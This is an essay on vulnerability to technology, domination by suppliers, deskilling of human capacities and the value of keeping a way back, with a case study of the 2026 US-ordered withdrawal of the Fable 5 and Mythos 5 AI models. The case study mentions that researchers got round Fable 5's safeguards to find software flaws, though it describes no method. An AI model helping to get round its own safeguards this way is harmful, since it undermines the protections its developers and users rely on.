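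Herbert Marcuse, a Marxist, argued that workers in rich countries had not revolted because the industrial economy had bought them off with goods. On this account, people with more to lose are less likely to object. Gerrie's scale runs from hippies on self-sufficient communes, who have the least to lose, to industrial leaders, who have the most. Illich similarly complained that an occasional trip to Acapulco makes the ordinary air passenger an accomplice in a system that mainly serves a few frequent flyers. But calling these goods a bribe assumes that people would reject the system without them. Someone who likes her washing machine may have thought about it and decided that it is a good thing.

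Jacques Ellul compared technology to a cult. In his view, it gives people a project larger than themselves, and it inspires awe because nobody understands more than a small part of it. People have to accept it whole, as they would a religion. They are scandalised by the suggestion that it causes harm, and they trust more technology to repair any damage. Marshall McLuhan's explanation was closer to habit. He thought of tools as extensions of the body and mind, so people busy with a task don't notice a familiar tool any more than they notice their own hands.

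Gerrie prefers McLuhan's version. Marcuse blames industrialists and Ellul blames scientists, and Gerrie thinks singling out a group distracts from how deeply everyone is involved. McLuhan's version also leads to the practical advice that decisions about a technology should include people who don't use it, because outsiders can often see a habit that the people who have it cannot. In the car town, that would have meant consulting the bus passengers.

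These comparisons have not been tested as explanations, and governments have restricted many popular technologies. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit the chlorofluorocarbons then common in refrigerators and spray cans, because these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Ellul might have pointed out that manufacturers mostly switched to other chemicals, and that nobody had to give up refrigeration. It seems much harder for people to turn against a way of living built around a product than against the product itself.

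### Dependence on things and on people

The second version of the vulnerability argument is about some people's power over others. A car town can come about without anyone wanting such power. In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Rousseau distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on men, which comes from society. He thought dependence on things did no harm to freedom, but dependence on men corrupted both masters and servants. He therefore wanted a young child to come up against things rather than other people's wills. A boy who breaks his bedroom window should feel the wind, because he can't flatter or bully it and so may learn to be careful with windows.

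Adults cannot avoid depending on one another, and Rousseau's remedy was law. He argued that if no individual could bend the law, just as no one can bend the laws of nature, dependence on people would become much like dependence on things.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave a modern account of the same danger in *Republicanism* (1997). In his sense, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, without having to consider that person's interests or opinions, even if he never uses that power. A slave with a kindly master may go for years without a harsh word, but still has to watch the master's moods and stay on his good side. Pettit does not count the interference of a fair law as domination, because people can challenge the law and have some control over those who make it.

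Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom as the absence of interference, replied that what matters is the probability of interference. If the master is very unlikely to step in, his power to do so takes away little of the slave's freedom. Pettit answered that a slave does not become free by flattering his master into leaving him alone. The disagreement affects how much anyone should worry about a supplier that has never cut off a customer. Carter and Kramer's view makes that record reassuring if it is likely to continue, while on Pettit's view the customer is still at the supplier's mercy.

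A remote service, which runs on a supplier's computers and reaches its users over the internet, involves both of Rousseau's kinds of dependence, on things and on people. It can break down like any other thing, as when a storm causes an outage. But it also needs the supplier's continuing consent, whereas a hammer keeps working whatever its manufacturer decides. Users can easily overlook their dependence on the supplier because the service appears on the screen beside programs they own.

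The same software can make its users more or less dependent on other people, depending on who controls the copy. If someone downloads an AI model and runs it on her own computer, she still needs electricity and working hardware, but the developer can't take the file back. Moving the supplier's computers closer to the user gives less protection. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that keeping data and computing in France would not stop someone from switching off an American service.

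### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

That warning followed a real case. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced AI model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

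The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws.

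The withdrawal is better evidence of power than of harm. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. But the model had been available for only three days, hardly long enough for hospitals to forget how to work without it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. If the same order had come after five years of use, when the older models had been retired and the staff who remembered the previous system had left, the hospitals would have been much worse off. Such exclusion can also extend well beyond one model. According to the French AI and Digital Council, Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use digital services developed in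 the United States.

Under Pettit's theory, the checks on this power matter. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis for the order plausible on its face, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Pettit would also ask whether the people affected could challenge it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) notes that there were no public criteria and that the government and the company negotiated in private. Even the partial return of Mythos 5 depended on the Commerce Secretary's judgement about which "trusted partners" could have it, according to a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

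Few people in this dispute thought governments should have no such power. A state that could not stop a dangerous product would leave its citizens exposed to whoever misused it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law. The Atlantic Council proposed published criteria, a right of appeal, a written finding sent to Congress within 48 hours, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. This is close to Rousseau's remedy, since people can plan around a published rule much as they plan around the weather. But a 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown, and American law might not give a hospital in Manchester any say, even though the order was aimed at foreigners.

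Pettit also predicts that people will try to please a power that has not yet interfered with them. On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, said that at the administration's request it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, treats Anthropic's experience as an implicit threat to the rest of the industry. OpenAI's decision is consistent with Pettit's account but does not prove it, because OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns. The government had called its framework for reviewing new models voluntary, but had still not published it in October, as Conner noted in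 *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

### Older dangers, rival suppliers and mutual dependence

Defenders of technology reply that people were vulnerable long before they had machines to depend on. In *Mass Starvation* (2017), Alex de Waal estimated that great famines killed an average of nearly a million people a year between 1870 and 1980, and less than a tenth as many a year since. He gave much of the credit for the decline to politics, but transport also helped. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that in colonial India, a lack of rain was much less likely to cause famine in districts with railways.

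Suppose a village lives on its own grain, and the harvest fails one year in ten. Then a railway arrives that can bring grain from elsewhere in all but one year in a hundred, when the trains stop. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the villagers now go hungry only when both happen in the same year, which is one year in a thousand. Encouraged by this, they plant cotton instead and buy all their food. Now they go hungry whenever the trains stop, one year in a hundred. That is a tenth as often as before the railway came, but ten times as often as if they had kept growing grain.

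Both sides can use this village as evidence. Over a thousand years, the railway prevents 90 of the 100 hungry years the village would once have had, and keeping its grain fields would have prevented nine more. Whether giving them up was a mistake depends on how much the cotton earns and how bad a year without trains would be. Illich could accept the example, since he credited purified water and insulin with saving lives and objected to what happened after the second threshold. A critic who compares the cotton village only with one that kept its grain, and not with the village before the railway, leaves out most of the benefit.

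Competition is another answer, at least to worries about power. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is not absolutely dependent on any one of them. He contrasted such tradesmen with a feudal lord's retainers, who had no one else to support them. The same reasoning applies to buyers. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI, which limited Anthropic's power over them.

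It did much less to limit the power of the US government, which could pressure both companies. Rivals protect a customer only if no single party can stop them all, just as the taxi was no help to Perrow's job applicant. A Chinese model would be outside American control, but might expose its users to pressure from a different government. Competition doesn't solve the problem of a radical monopoly either, since a person who needs a car gains little freedom from a choice of makes.

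European governments have looked for more independent alternatives. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a proposed EU law meant to prevent any supplier from having a "kill switch" over sensitive public services. According to Nolan, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet the law's strong standard of European control. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe might do better to build smaller, more efficient models and form alliances than to race the United States. Wachter doubted that closing a gap in ability of only a few percentage points would be worth the cost. A hospital, for example, may be better off with a slightly worse model that nobody else can switch off.

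The last reply is that any division of labour makes people depend on one another, which restrains everyone. A baker needs customers as much as they need bread. Rozenshtein thought the US government wanted a quick settlement with Anthropic partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that using such power might encourage allies to depend less on American AI in future. The United States also depends on Europe, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

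Mutual dependence protects people best when each side could hurt the other about equally and about as quickly. According to official figures that Nolan cites, the EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology from outside its borders. If the Netherlands refused to sell new machines to American chipmakers, a chip shortage might take months or years to develop, whereas Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 in an evening.

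## The view that some human capacities should not be handed over

Some philosophers worry that people who depend on technology will lose certain core capacities. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, allows that people may lose skills such as hunting, basket-weaving or coding without harm, but argues that losing the capacity to reason, to form relationships or to direct their own efforts always matters. A hospital that distrusts its AI supplier can find another one or run a model on its own computers. Neither step would help someone who has stopped making her own decisions, because the technology she relies on still works and nobody has cut her off from it.

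A basket woven by a machine is still a basket, but someone who has a machine write to her friend, remember his birthday and work out how to console him may not have much of a friendship. Appiah calls the loss of judgement, imagination and empathy "constitutive de-skilling", because he thinks these abilities make people human. In the same passage, which appears in Petit Fours' *On deskilling, policy work, and good parties* (2025), he adds that they are daily practices, not backups. A driver might keep up her map-reading in case her navigation device fails, but people use empathy every day.

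### Ferdman's core capacities

Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Israel, separates skills, such as navigating or composing music, from core capacities, which she compares to virtues. She lists four groups:

- **Epistemic capacities** are those people use to think and to weigh reasons for their beliefs. They include practical wisdom, or doing the right thing in the right way for the right reason.
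- **Social capacities** cover morality, and the care that friendship and love require.
- **Creativity** means combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, without relying merely on luck or a mechanical procedure.
- **The capacity to will** is the ability to make an effort and persist through difficulty towards a valuable goal.

Physical capacities belong with these, though she leaves them aside. The will is special among them because developing any of the other capacities is hard work.

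Ferdman's argument rests on developmental perfectionism, a theory descended from Aristotle. On this theory, people flourish by developing and using their human capacities in a well-rounded life. Knowledge, beauty and friendship are good in themselves, and people achieve them by using their capacities well. Since that use is part of the achievement, it is good in itself too. She borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which a climber who reaches the summit of Everest has achieved something that a passenger who arrives by helicopter has not.

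The example works because people climb Everest for the sake of climbing it. A doctor trying to reach an injured climber should take the helicopter if she can, and much everyday work is more like the rescue. Perfectionism gives people a reason to do some of their own reasoning and caring, but it doesn't specify when.

*No, AI won't deskill students*, a 2026 essay on university teaching, defends the opposite view. It argues that if a machine does a task reliably, people no longer need the ability and are no worse off without it, as with long division. One reader replied that a machine for lifting weights doesn't remove the benefit of lifting them yourself. The essay mentions other reasons for valuing skills, such as independence and the pleasure of being good at something, but considers only abilities people still need. It therefore doesn't answer Ferdman, who thinks the core capacities are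 valuable whether or not anyone needs them. It is hard to see what experiment could settle this disagreement.

### Practice, mentors and surroundings

Ferdman argues that acquiring a capacity takes long practice, including mistakes and disappointments, until people can start and steer the activity themselves. They usually need a mentor as well. A trainee teacher who sits in on an experienced colleague's lessons learns to tell a confused class from a bored one, and comes to see why the difference matters. Ferdman calls this "shared valuing", and thinks it develops much more easily when people are physically together.

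A capacity can therefore decline because people stop practising it or because they stop caring about it, and each makes the other more likely. Someone who has only skimmed books knows little about what careful reading offers, so she is unlikely to encourage it in her children. Once most people are like her, a child who wants to learn will struggle to find a teacher, much as the remaining bus riders in the car town lost their service.

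Ferdman blames environments more than individuals because she thinks it unrealistic to expect people to rely on willpower alone to resist handing over their capacities. That would require what the philosopher Carl Mitcham calls "virtuous superheroes". She describes surroundings by their affordances, meaning the actions they make possible and encourage. A library, for example, encourages reading, and reading exercises the mind. A "capacity-hostile" environment offers few such activities and discourages people from looking for them elsewhere. Ferdman concludes that people owe one another better surroundings, including libraries, community centres and better software.

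Ferdman doesn't object to all automation, and gives the washing machine as an example of a tool that frees people from drudgery. She is concerned about the combined effect. Suppose a man exercises his judgement every day by planning meals, finding his way, budgeting, answering difficult messages and arranging to see friends. Each year, software takes over one of these activities. After a year he still does four of them himself, perhaps with more time for each. After five years he does none, though each decision to hand one over looked as reasonable as the last. A series of harmless losses could in this way add up to a serious one. Ferdman's theory is hard to apply to such a case because she doesn't say how much practice is enough.

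Her main case is the AI personal assistant. She accepts using one to arrange a day or test an idea, but worries about people who ask it how to find a partner, choose a career or settle a quarrel, and then follow its plan. In her terms, they become plan-followers instead of plan-formers. They respond to its prompts, and if the plan fails they can blame the assistant and learn nothing. Unlike a good human mentor, who knows when to step back, the assistant is always available.

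One of Ferdman's examples doesn't fit this description well. Sunsama, a scheduling app, fills its user's empty time slots and reminds her when to take a break. But it also prompts her to rank the day's tasks, connect them to her goals for the week and write about what she accomplished, which is some of the thinking Ferdman wants people to do. Ferdman also suggests that companies could design assistants as temporary training tools, with time limits, unexpected suggestions and encouragement to talk to other people.

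### Moral skills, capabilities and autonomy

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks moral skills are the capacities people should not hand over. She argues that people need these skills before they can develop practical wisdom or a good character, and she has examined how automated weapons, new media and social robots might weaken them. Someone who nurses a parent through a long illness gets a lot of practice at being patient and noticing what another person needs. If a robot does the nursing, the parent may be just as comfortable, but the son or daughter gets less of that practice.

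This view is a prediction about people as well as a claim about what is valuable. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* notes that the technology is too new for anyone to wait for a long-term study of its effect on moral skill, and proposes testing the prediction with shorter psychological experiments.

Vallor also thinks technology could make people more morally skilled. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on her work to suggest that people who lose technical skills might gain in judgement and virtue. But it also points out that people have good reason to prioritise whichever system frees the most attention, so they may hand over the same narrow task every time and lose that skill entirely.

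In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor describes wisdom as expertise combined with a habit of responsible self-regulation, guided by one's values as a whole. She fears that machine expertise, or something resembling it, will look like a convenient substitute for wisdom. She also claims that AI and automation are acceptable only when used to support people's moral and intellectual improvement. Taken literally, this is much stricter than Ferdman's view and would seem to rule out machines that only save effort, such as one that does the laundry.

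Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities has a political purpose. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) and later books, she argued that a decent society must bring every citizen up to a minimum level in ten areas:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings

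She gave practical reason and affiliation a special role because they shape how people pursue everything else.

For Nussbaum, a capability is a real opportunity. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but the person fasting could eat. Nussbaum generally wanted governments to secure such opportunities and let adults decide whether to take them, while Ferdman thinks people cannot flourish without using their capacities. The difference matters most for abilities that need practice, because someone who let others do her reasoning for ten years might lose the ability, and with it the opportunity, to reason for herself. Nussbaum partly allowed for this. She thought societies could require children to attend school, and had more reason to promote the use of an ability if other capabilities depended on it.

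*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses autonomy as the test. It treats robot vacuum cleaners and pocket calculators as harmless, but sees something wrong with relying on a language model to choose whom to date, or to write one's first academic essay. The skills it would protect are:

1. general capacities for making informed decisions over the course of a life;
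2. skills a community needs to reach and maintain democratic decision-making;
3. capacities that AI cannot simulate in the first place, such as moral cognition and decisions based on values.

A proposal by César Hidalgo, then at MIT, shows why the second group might matter. According to Monash Lens' *Social de-skilling*, he suggested letting personalised digital agents vote on people's behalf, because citizens lack the time and attention to inform themselves. An agent might match a citizen's views better than her own hurried vote, but if everyone used one, people would have much less reason to follow a public argument or try to persuade their neighbours.

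The abstract names four arguments for its list but doesn't develop them. The argument from unhealthy dependence is presumably about people who can't make a decision without consulting a machine. Another concerns an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that could disable electronics over a wide area and leave people to manage without them. The argument from the human value of autonomy would hold that running one's own life is worthwhile even if a machine would run it better. The last is based on the right to an open future, the philosopher Joel Feinberg's phrase for a child's right to reach adulthood with important choices still available.

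These arguments support keeping different capacities. The pulse gives people at least as much reason to keep up first aid and pump repair as to choose their own dates, while autonomy gives them little reason to learn about pumps. The right to an open future applies most clearly to children. It would explain why the first academic essay matters more than the fiftieth, but it has little bearing on a retired lawyer who has had a lifetime of practice and wants some help with her letters.

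It is also possible to draw the line around activities instead of capacities. *Outsourcing thinking* (2026) quotes a list by the writer Andy Masley of cases in which people should do their own thinking:

- it builds unspoken knowledge they will need later;
- it expresses care for someone;
- the experience is valuable in itself;
- faking it would be deceptive;
- it is vitally important to get the answer right, and they don't fully trust whoever would do it for them.

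This explains more easily why someone might let software write a complaint about a parking fine but not a letter of condolence, though both use the same ability. *Outsourcing thinking* largely accepts the list, despite disagreeing with Masley about much else. It attributes the remaining dispute to how many activities fall under each heading, so people who agree on the list can evidently still disagree about most of their daily activities.

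### Verse, arithmetic, navigation, programming and moral judgement

Few of these writers discuss all five abilities, so some of what follows is an inference from their principles.

Learning verse by heart has the weakest claim to protection. It isn't on Ferdman's list, Nussbaum's citizens could enjoy poetry from a book, and few people need it to run their own lives. Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves*, the 2026 founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, gives a reason for some regret if the practice is lost. Following a tradition that goes back to Augustine, Boyd holds that people use memory to interpret what they know and to form a sense of who they are, not only to retrieve data. At a funeral, someone who knows a poem by heart may recall a line she wouldn't have thought to search for.

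The accounts differ more sharply on arithmetic. The fundamental skills proposal allows people to rely on calculators, while Nussbaum included basic mathematical training in her description of thought and imagination. But informed decisions need some feeling for numbers. A borrower who thinks 3 per cent a month sounds cheap will owe about £1,426 after a year on a loan of £1,000 if she repays nothing. A calculator would give her that figure, but only if she thought to work it out. The proposal's own standard therefore seems to require people to keep the skill of rough estimation, even if they can give up long division.

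Ferdman says people can sometimes lose the skill of navigation without harm, but navigation is also among the everyday activities whose combined automation worries her. Nussbaum's list includes being able to move freely from place to place, which a navigation device helps people to do. Boyd admires orienteers, who cross forests with a map and compass, for their close connection to the land. Maps would also have a more practical use if the electromagnetic pulse disabled navigation devices.

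*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) comes close to Ferdman's view on programming. It defines autonomy as making decisions and acting on values that are significantly one's own, and argues that people can lose it in one area while keeping it elsewhere. A programmer who becomes worse at writing code alone may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with an assistant than she used to write alone. The paper treats losing control over one's decisions and values as much more serious. Vallor's account of wisdom suggests a further condition, which is that if the program calculates drug doses, the person responsible for it needs enough expertise to know when to reject it.

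Scientific research is harder to place. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that society may give up driving for safety and convenience, but calls science and discovery fundamental to human society. It adds the practical point that people need hands-on knowledge to evaluate a surprising result from an AI system. This is a good reason to keep some expert scientists, but it doesn't show that everyone should be able to do science, since most people have never made a scientific discovery and many of them have lived well.

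All four accounts protect moral judgement, but they differ over an adult who chooses to defer. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about every moral question and always follows its good advice. Ferdman and Vallor would think her life poorer for the lack of practice. Nussbaum could let her choose such a life, as she would let someone join a strict religious order, provided the woman remained able to leave it. The fundamental skills proposal provides two objections, one based on her autonomy and the other on the claim that AI can't simulate moral cognition. If an AI system could simulate it, only the objection based on autonomy would remain.

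### Lists of essentials change

Past judgments about human capacities are a reason to be cautious about what seems essential today. Teachers of rhetoric in ancient Rome treated memory as one of the five parts of their art, and Oxford and Cambridge required applicants to know Latin until about 1960. A philosopher listing essential abilities in either period might well have included some that most people now do without. Aristotle, from whom perfectionists take much of their theory, believed that slaves had no capacity for deliberation and that women's deliberation lacked authority.

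Boyd replies that human capacities stay remarkably constant while people express them in different ways. A Roman orator and a modern lawyer both have to understand a case and persuade an audience, though only the orator memorises the speech. This is plausible, but a defender who describes capacities broadly enough to fit every period will find that hardly any tool threatens them. If she describes them narrowly enough to rule something out, such as letting software write a first essay, she may be defending the customs of her own time.

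The philosopher Charles Ess gives a reason not to be reassured by how easily people adapt. In his reading of *Brave New World*, people no longer suffer from being unfree because they have forgotten, or never learned, what autonomy was about. If he is right, a later generation's contentment doesn't prove that it lost nothing. But someone who values memorising verse could say the same of modern readers, so the argument can defend almost any ability that people no longer miss.

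Nussbaum treated her list as open to revision, which seems the right response. The modern lists also agree more than the history might suggest. Appiah includes imagination, Ferdman includes the will, and the fundamental skills proposal includes democratic participation, but they all include judgement about what to do. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the writers had reached it independently, but Ferdman and Nussbaum both draw on Aristotle, as does much of the writing on practical wisdom.

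### Capacities people exercise with tools

A person may also keep a capacity while using a tool to exercise it. Clark and Chalmers would count some tools as parts of the mind, but the objection doesn't depend on that claim. In *Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new "orchestration expertise" in people who work with AI. These people first realise what the technology makes possible, then learn how far to trust it and how to combine its abilities with their own judgement, and eventually rethink how they do the work. *No, AI won't deskill students* adds that judging work is a different skill from producing it. Football coaches are often mediocre players, and a good editor may be unable to write a novel.

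Ferdman can accept much of this. Her test is whether the person starts and steers the activity. Otto had already accepted what he wrote in his notebook, but someone who follows an assistant's career plan may never have considered whether they want the career. If they ask for five plans, reject four and rewrite the other, they are using the assistant as a tool while exercising judgement.

Buijsman and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that skilled users need to notice when a tool is failing, and AI systems often give them no clear warning. A broken shovel looks and feels broken, and radiologists learn the signs that a patient's movement will spoil a scan. With AI, people often can't easily tell when to stop and think. A person with a calculator has some protection if she knows that 19 times 11 is about 200, because an answer of 2,090 will make her check whether she typed an extra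 zero. Without that rough sense, she would have little control over the result.

The dispute is narrower for experts than for beginners. An editor who can't write novels can still judge them, having read hundreds and argued about many. *No, AI won't deskill students* accepts that producing work is one way to learn to judge it, and would protect some early stages of learning from machine help. It also argues that students could learn to judge by assessing a machine's work and having a teacher correct their assessments. If that works as well as writing does, schools could drop many essays without students losing the ability to judge work.

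### Disability and ordinary dependence

A list of essential human abilities may demean people who lack one of them. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre complained that moral philosophers usually wrote as if their readers were always healthy and rational, and as if disabled people were a separate group. Everyone depends on others in infancy, and most people do again in illness or old age. He thought people needed virtues to acknowledge this dependence, including the ability to receive help gracefully.

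The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay makes a related argument, drawing on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and needs constant care. *Love's Labor* (1999) argued that theories of justice had ignored both people like Sesha and those who look after them. Kittay bases human worth on relationships rather than the ability to reason, starting from the fact that everyone is "some mother's child". By that standard, Ferdman's warning that people without developed capacities lead "impoverished lives" sounds harsh, even though Ferdman is writing about technology.

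In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum discussed Kittay's daughter Sesha and insisted on the same list of capabilities for everyone, because a shorter one for disabled people could excuse society from helping them do as much as they can. But she also thought a cure, if one existed, would be good for Sesha, because the abilities Sesha lacks are important for a human being. Kittay objects to measuring her daughter's life by what is missing from it. Nussbaum's list works better as a set of demands on governments than as a measure of how well a particular person is living.

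Ferdman could give a similar reply, because she directs most of her criticism at environments. A society that stops teaching children to reason has wronged them, and saying so doesn't insult someone who could never have learned. She can also draw on MacIntyre, who wanted people to become independent practical reasoners and argued that they do so only with the help of parents, teachers and friends. Ferdman quotes him on the need to learn from such people, and both hold that people come to think for themselves by depending on others.

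Her emphasis on physical presence is harder to defend. She argues that people learn moral attention partly through one another's voices and gaze, and that doing this through a screen takes more effort and works less well. But blind people can't return a gaze, and some people who don't speak rely on a tablet to hold a conversation. For them, the technology may make friendship possible. Ferdman says only that relationships are harder without physical interaction, but for some of the people she leaves out, they may be easier.

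Boyd discusses a clearer case, that of Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame. She uses an app that describes the view from her phone's camera, and she uses ChatGPT to make practice problems that her screen reader can read. She had found numbers "impenetrable", but with this help she passed her required science and mathematics courses. With delivery robots, she no longer has to rely on other people's kindness for every meal, though she still goes out to eat with friends. She depends on these tools, and they let her reason, study and choose more freely.

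Boyd accepts that this is good news, but worries about a society in which machines replace the kindness of friends and strangers. The worry has some merit, since people who never have to help anyone may get worse at helping. But it would be unfair to make Simon wait for her lunch so that other students could practise being kind.

The same kind of help can also affect people differently. In later work, Nussbaum proposed letting guardians vote on behalf of people whose disabilities prevent them from voting. Hidalgo's digital agents would do something similar for citizens who could have followed the election themselves. Those citizens would give up a role in politics that they already had, while someone like Sesha would gain one through a guardian.

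## The view that dependence is acceptable while there is a way back

On this view, people can accept deep dependence on a technology if they could still give it up or replace it, and they need not first agree on which human abilities are essential. A woman can let an AI assistant plan her week as long as she could manage with a paper diary next month, and a hospital can keep its records on a supplier's software if it could change supplier or return to paper. The view appeals to people who distrust forecasts, because they can adopt a tool before they know whether it will turn out well, as long as they know they could do something about it if it turned out badly.

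### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known argument for keeping a way back. To avoid harm from a technology, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology, and he thought they could seldom do both at once. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow".

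Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the harm from leaded petrol. Now people know about the harm, but the residents of a town built around cars would have to move their offices, shops and houses to escape it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that other technologies grow up around the first one, so people can't change it without changing them too.

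Collingridge thought it hopeless to forecast the effects of a new technology, because nobody can list everything that might happen, let alone say how likely each thing is. Croy (1996) writes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people can never show a decision to be right and can only look for mistakes and correct them. He therefore advised them to prefer "corrigible" decisions. A decision is corrigible if people can find out quickly and cheaply that it was mistaken, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can soon repair at little expense.

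Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers who cite the dilemma often ignore Collingridge's practical advice. He favoured small units, short construction times and low fixed costs, and he criticised nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle for lacking them. Suppose a city expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity in ten years. One large power station would cost £4 billion, and ten small ones, built one a year, would cost £5 billion. If demand stops growing after four years, a city building small stations can stop after spending £2 billion, but a city building the large station will have it half-finished and will probably complete it.

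Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy based his main objection on this. In the example, the small stations are cheaper on average only if the chance that demand will stall exceeds one in three. If forecasting is as hopeless as Collingridge believed, the city can't know whether the extra £1 billion is worth paying. No one in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes either. Croy concluded that corrigibility needs some of the foresight it was meant to replace.

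Croy also thought that foresight comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could predict its effects much better than those of the car in 1908. He suggested that a society should always have some alternatives under development that are easy to correct. This is more realistic than making everything easy to correct, but it gives less protection once one alternative has driven out the rest.

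Finding the mistake can be as hard as correcting it. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which energy planners forecast high growth in demand and build enough capacity to meet it. Consumers then use the extra power, which makes the forecast look right. Experts can also delay discovery. In the 1930s the scientist Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Being able to change the limit was of little use while few others had the standing to contradict him.

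### Putting a price on an open choice

When people can estimate the chances, economics offers a way to calculate the value of flexibility. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the idea now called option value or quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing natural land. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

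A hospital that has just installed a new records system faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether to keep the old one. Keeping the old system costs 10 per period for two periods. The new system has a 10 per cent chance of failing in the second period, in which case the old one would save 160. Once the hospital scraps the old system, it can't get it back.

If the hospital has to decide once and for all, it should scrap the old system. Keeping it for both periods costs 20, and the expected saving is only 16 (10 per cent of 160), so on average the hospital would lose 4.

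Now suppose that experience in the first period shows whether the new system will fail. The hospital can pay 10 to keep the old system for one period, and then pay another 10 only if it learns that a failure is coming. Since there is a one-in-ten chance of that, the expected cost is 10 + 1 = 11. The expected saving is still 16, because the old system is there whenever the hospital needs it, so the hospital gains 5 on average instead of losing 4.

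Under Fisher and Hanemann's (1985) definition in *Quasi-Option Value*, the option value here is 9, the difference between losing 4 and gaining 5. It comes from the nine cases in ten in which the hospital learns that the new system is sound and saves the second payment of 10. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* would put the figure at 5, because it compares waiting with the best choice available without waiting, which is to scrap the old system at no cost. Waiting is the better choice by both measures.

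The answer changes if failure is less likely. The old system is worth keeping only if the chance of failure is above 12.5 per cent, or above about 6.7 per cent if the hospital can expect to learn more. If the chance is 5 per cent, the hospital should scrap the old system even though it can never undo the decision. Arrow and Fisher likewise held that irreversibility counts against an action but that the benefits may still outweigh it.

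This result doesn't depend on the hospital being especially cautious, because the calculation uses only averages. But someone has to learn something in time. If no one learns anything in the first period, the hospital again loses 4. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, made the same point about investors, who gain nothing by postponing a decision unless they learn by waiting. He included himself among the many analysts who had worked from averages as if no new information would arrive.

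Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann gave the example of oil companies that must drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, and they agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. New tools are often like this, since a school learns little about an AI tutor it never uses. But the hospital in the example is already using its new system, and the step it can't undo is scrapping the old one. Someone who wants a way back can therefore be relaxed about adopting new technology and object only when people propose to discard what it replaced.

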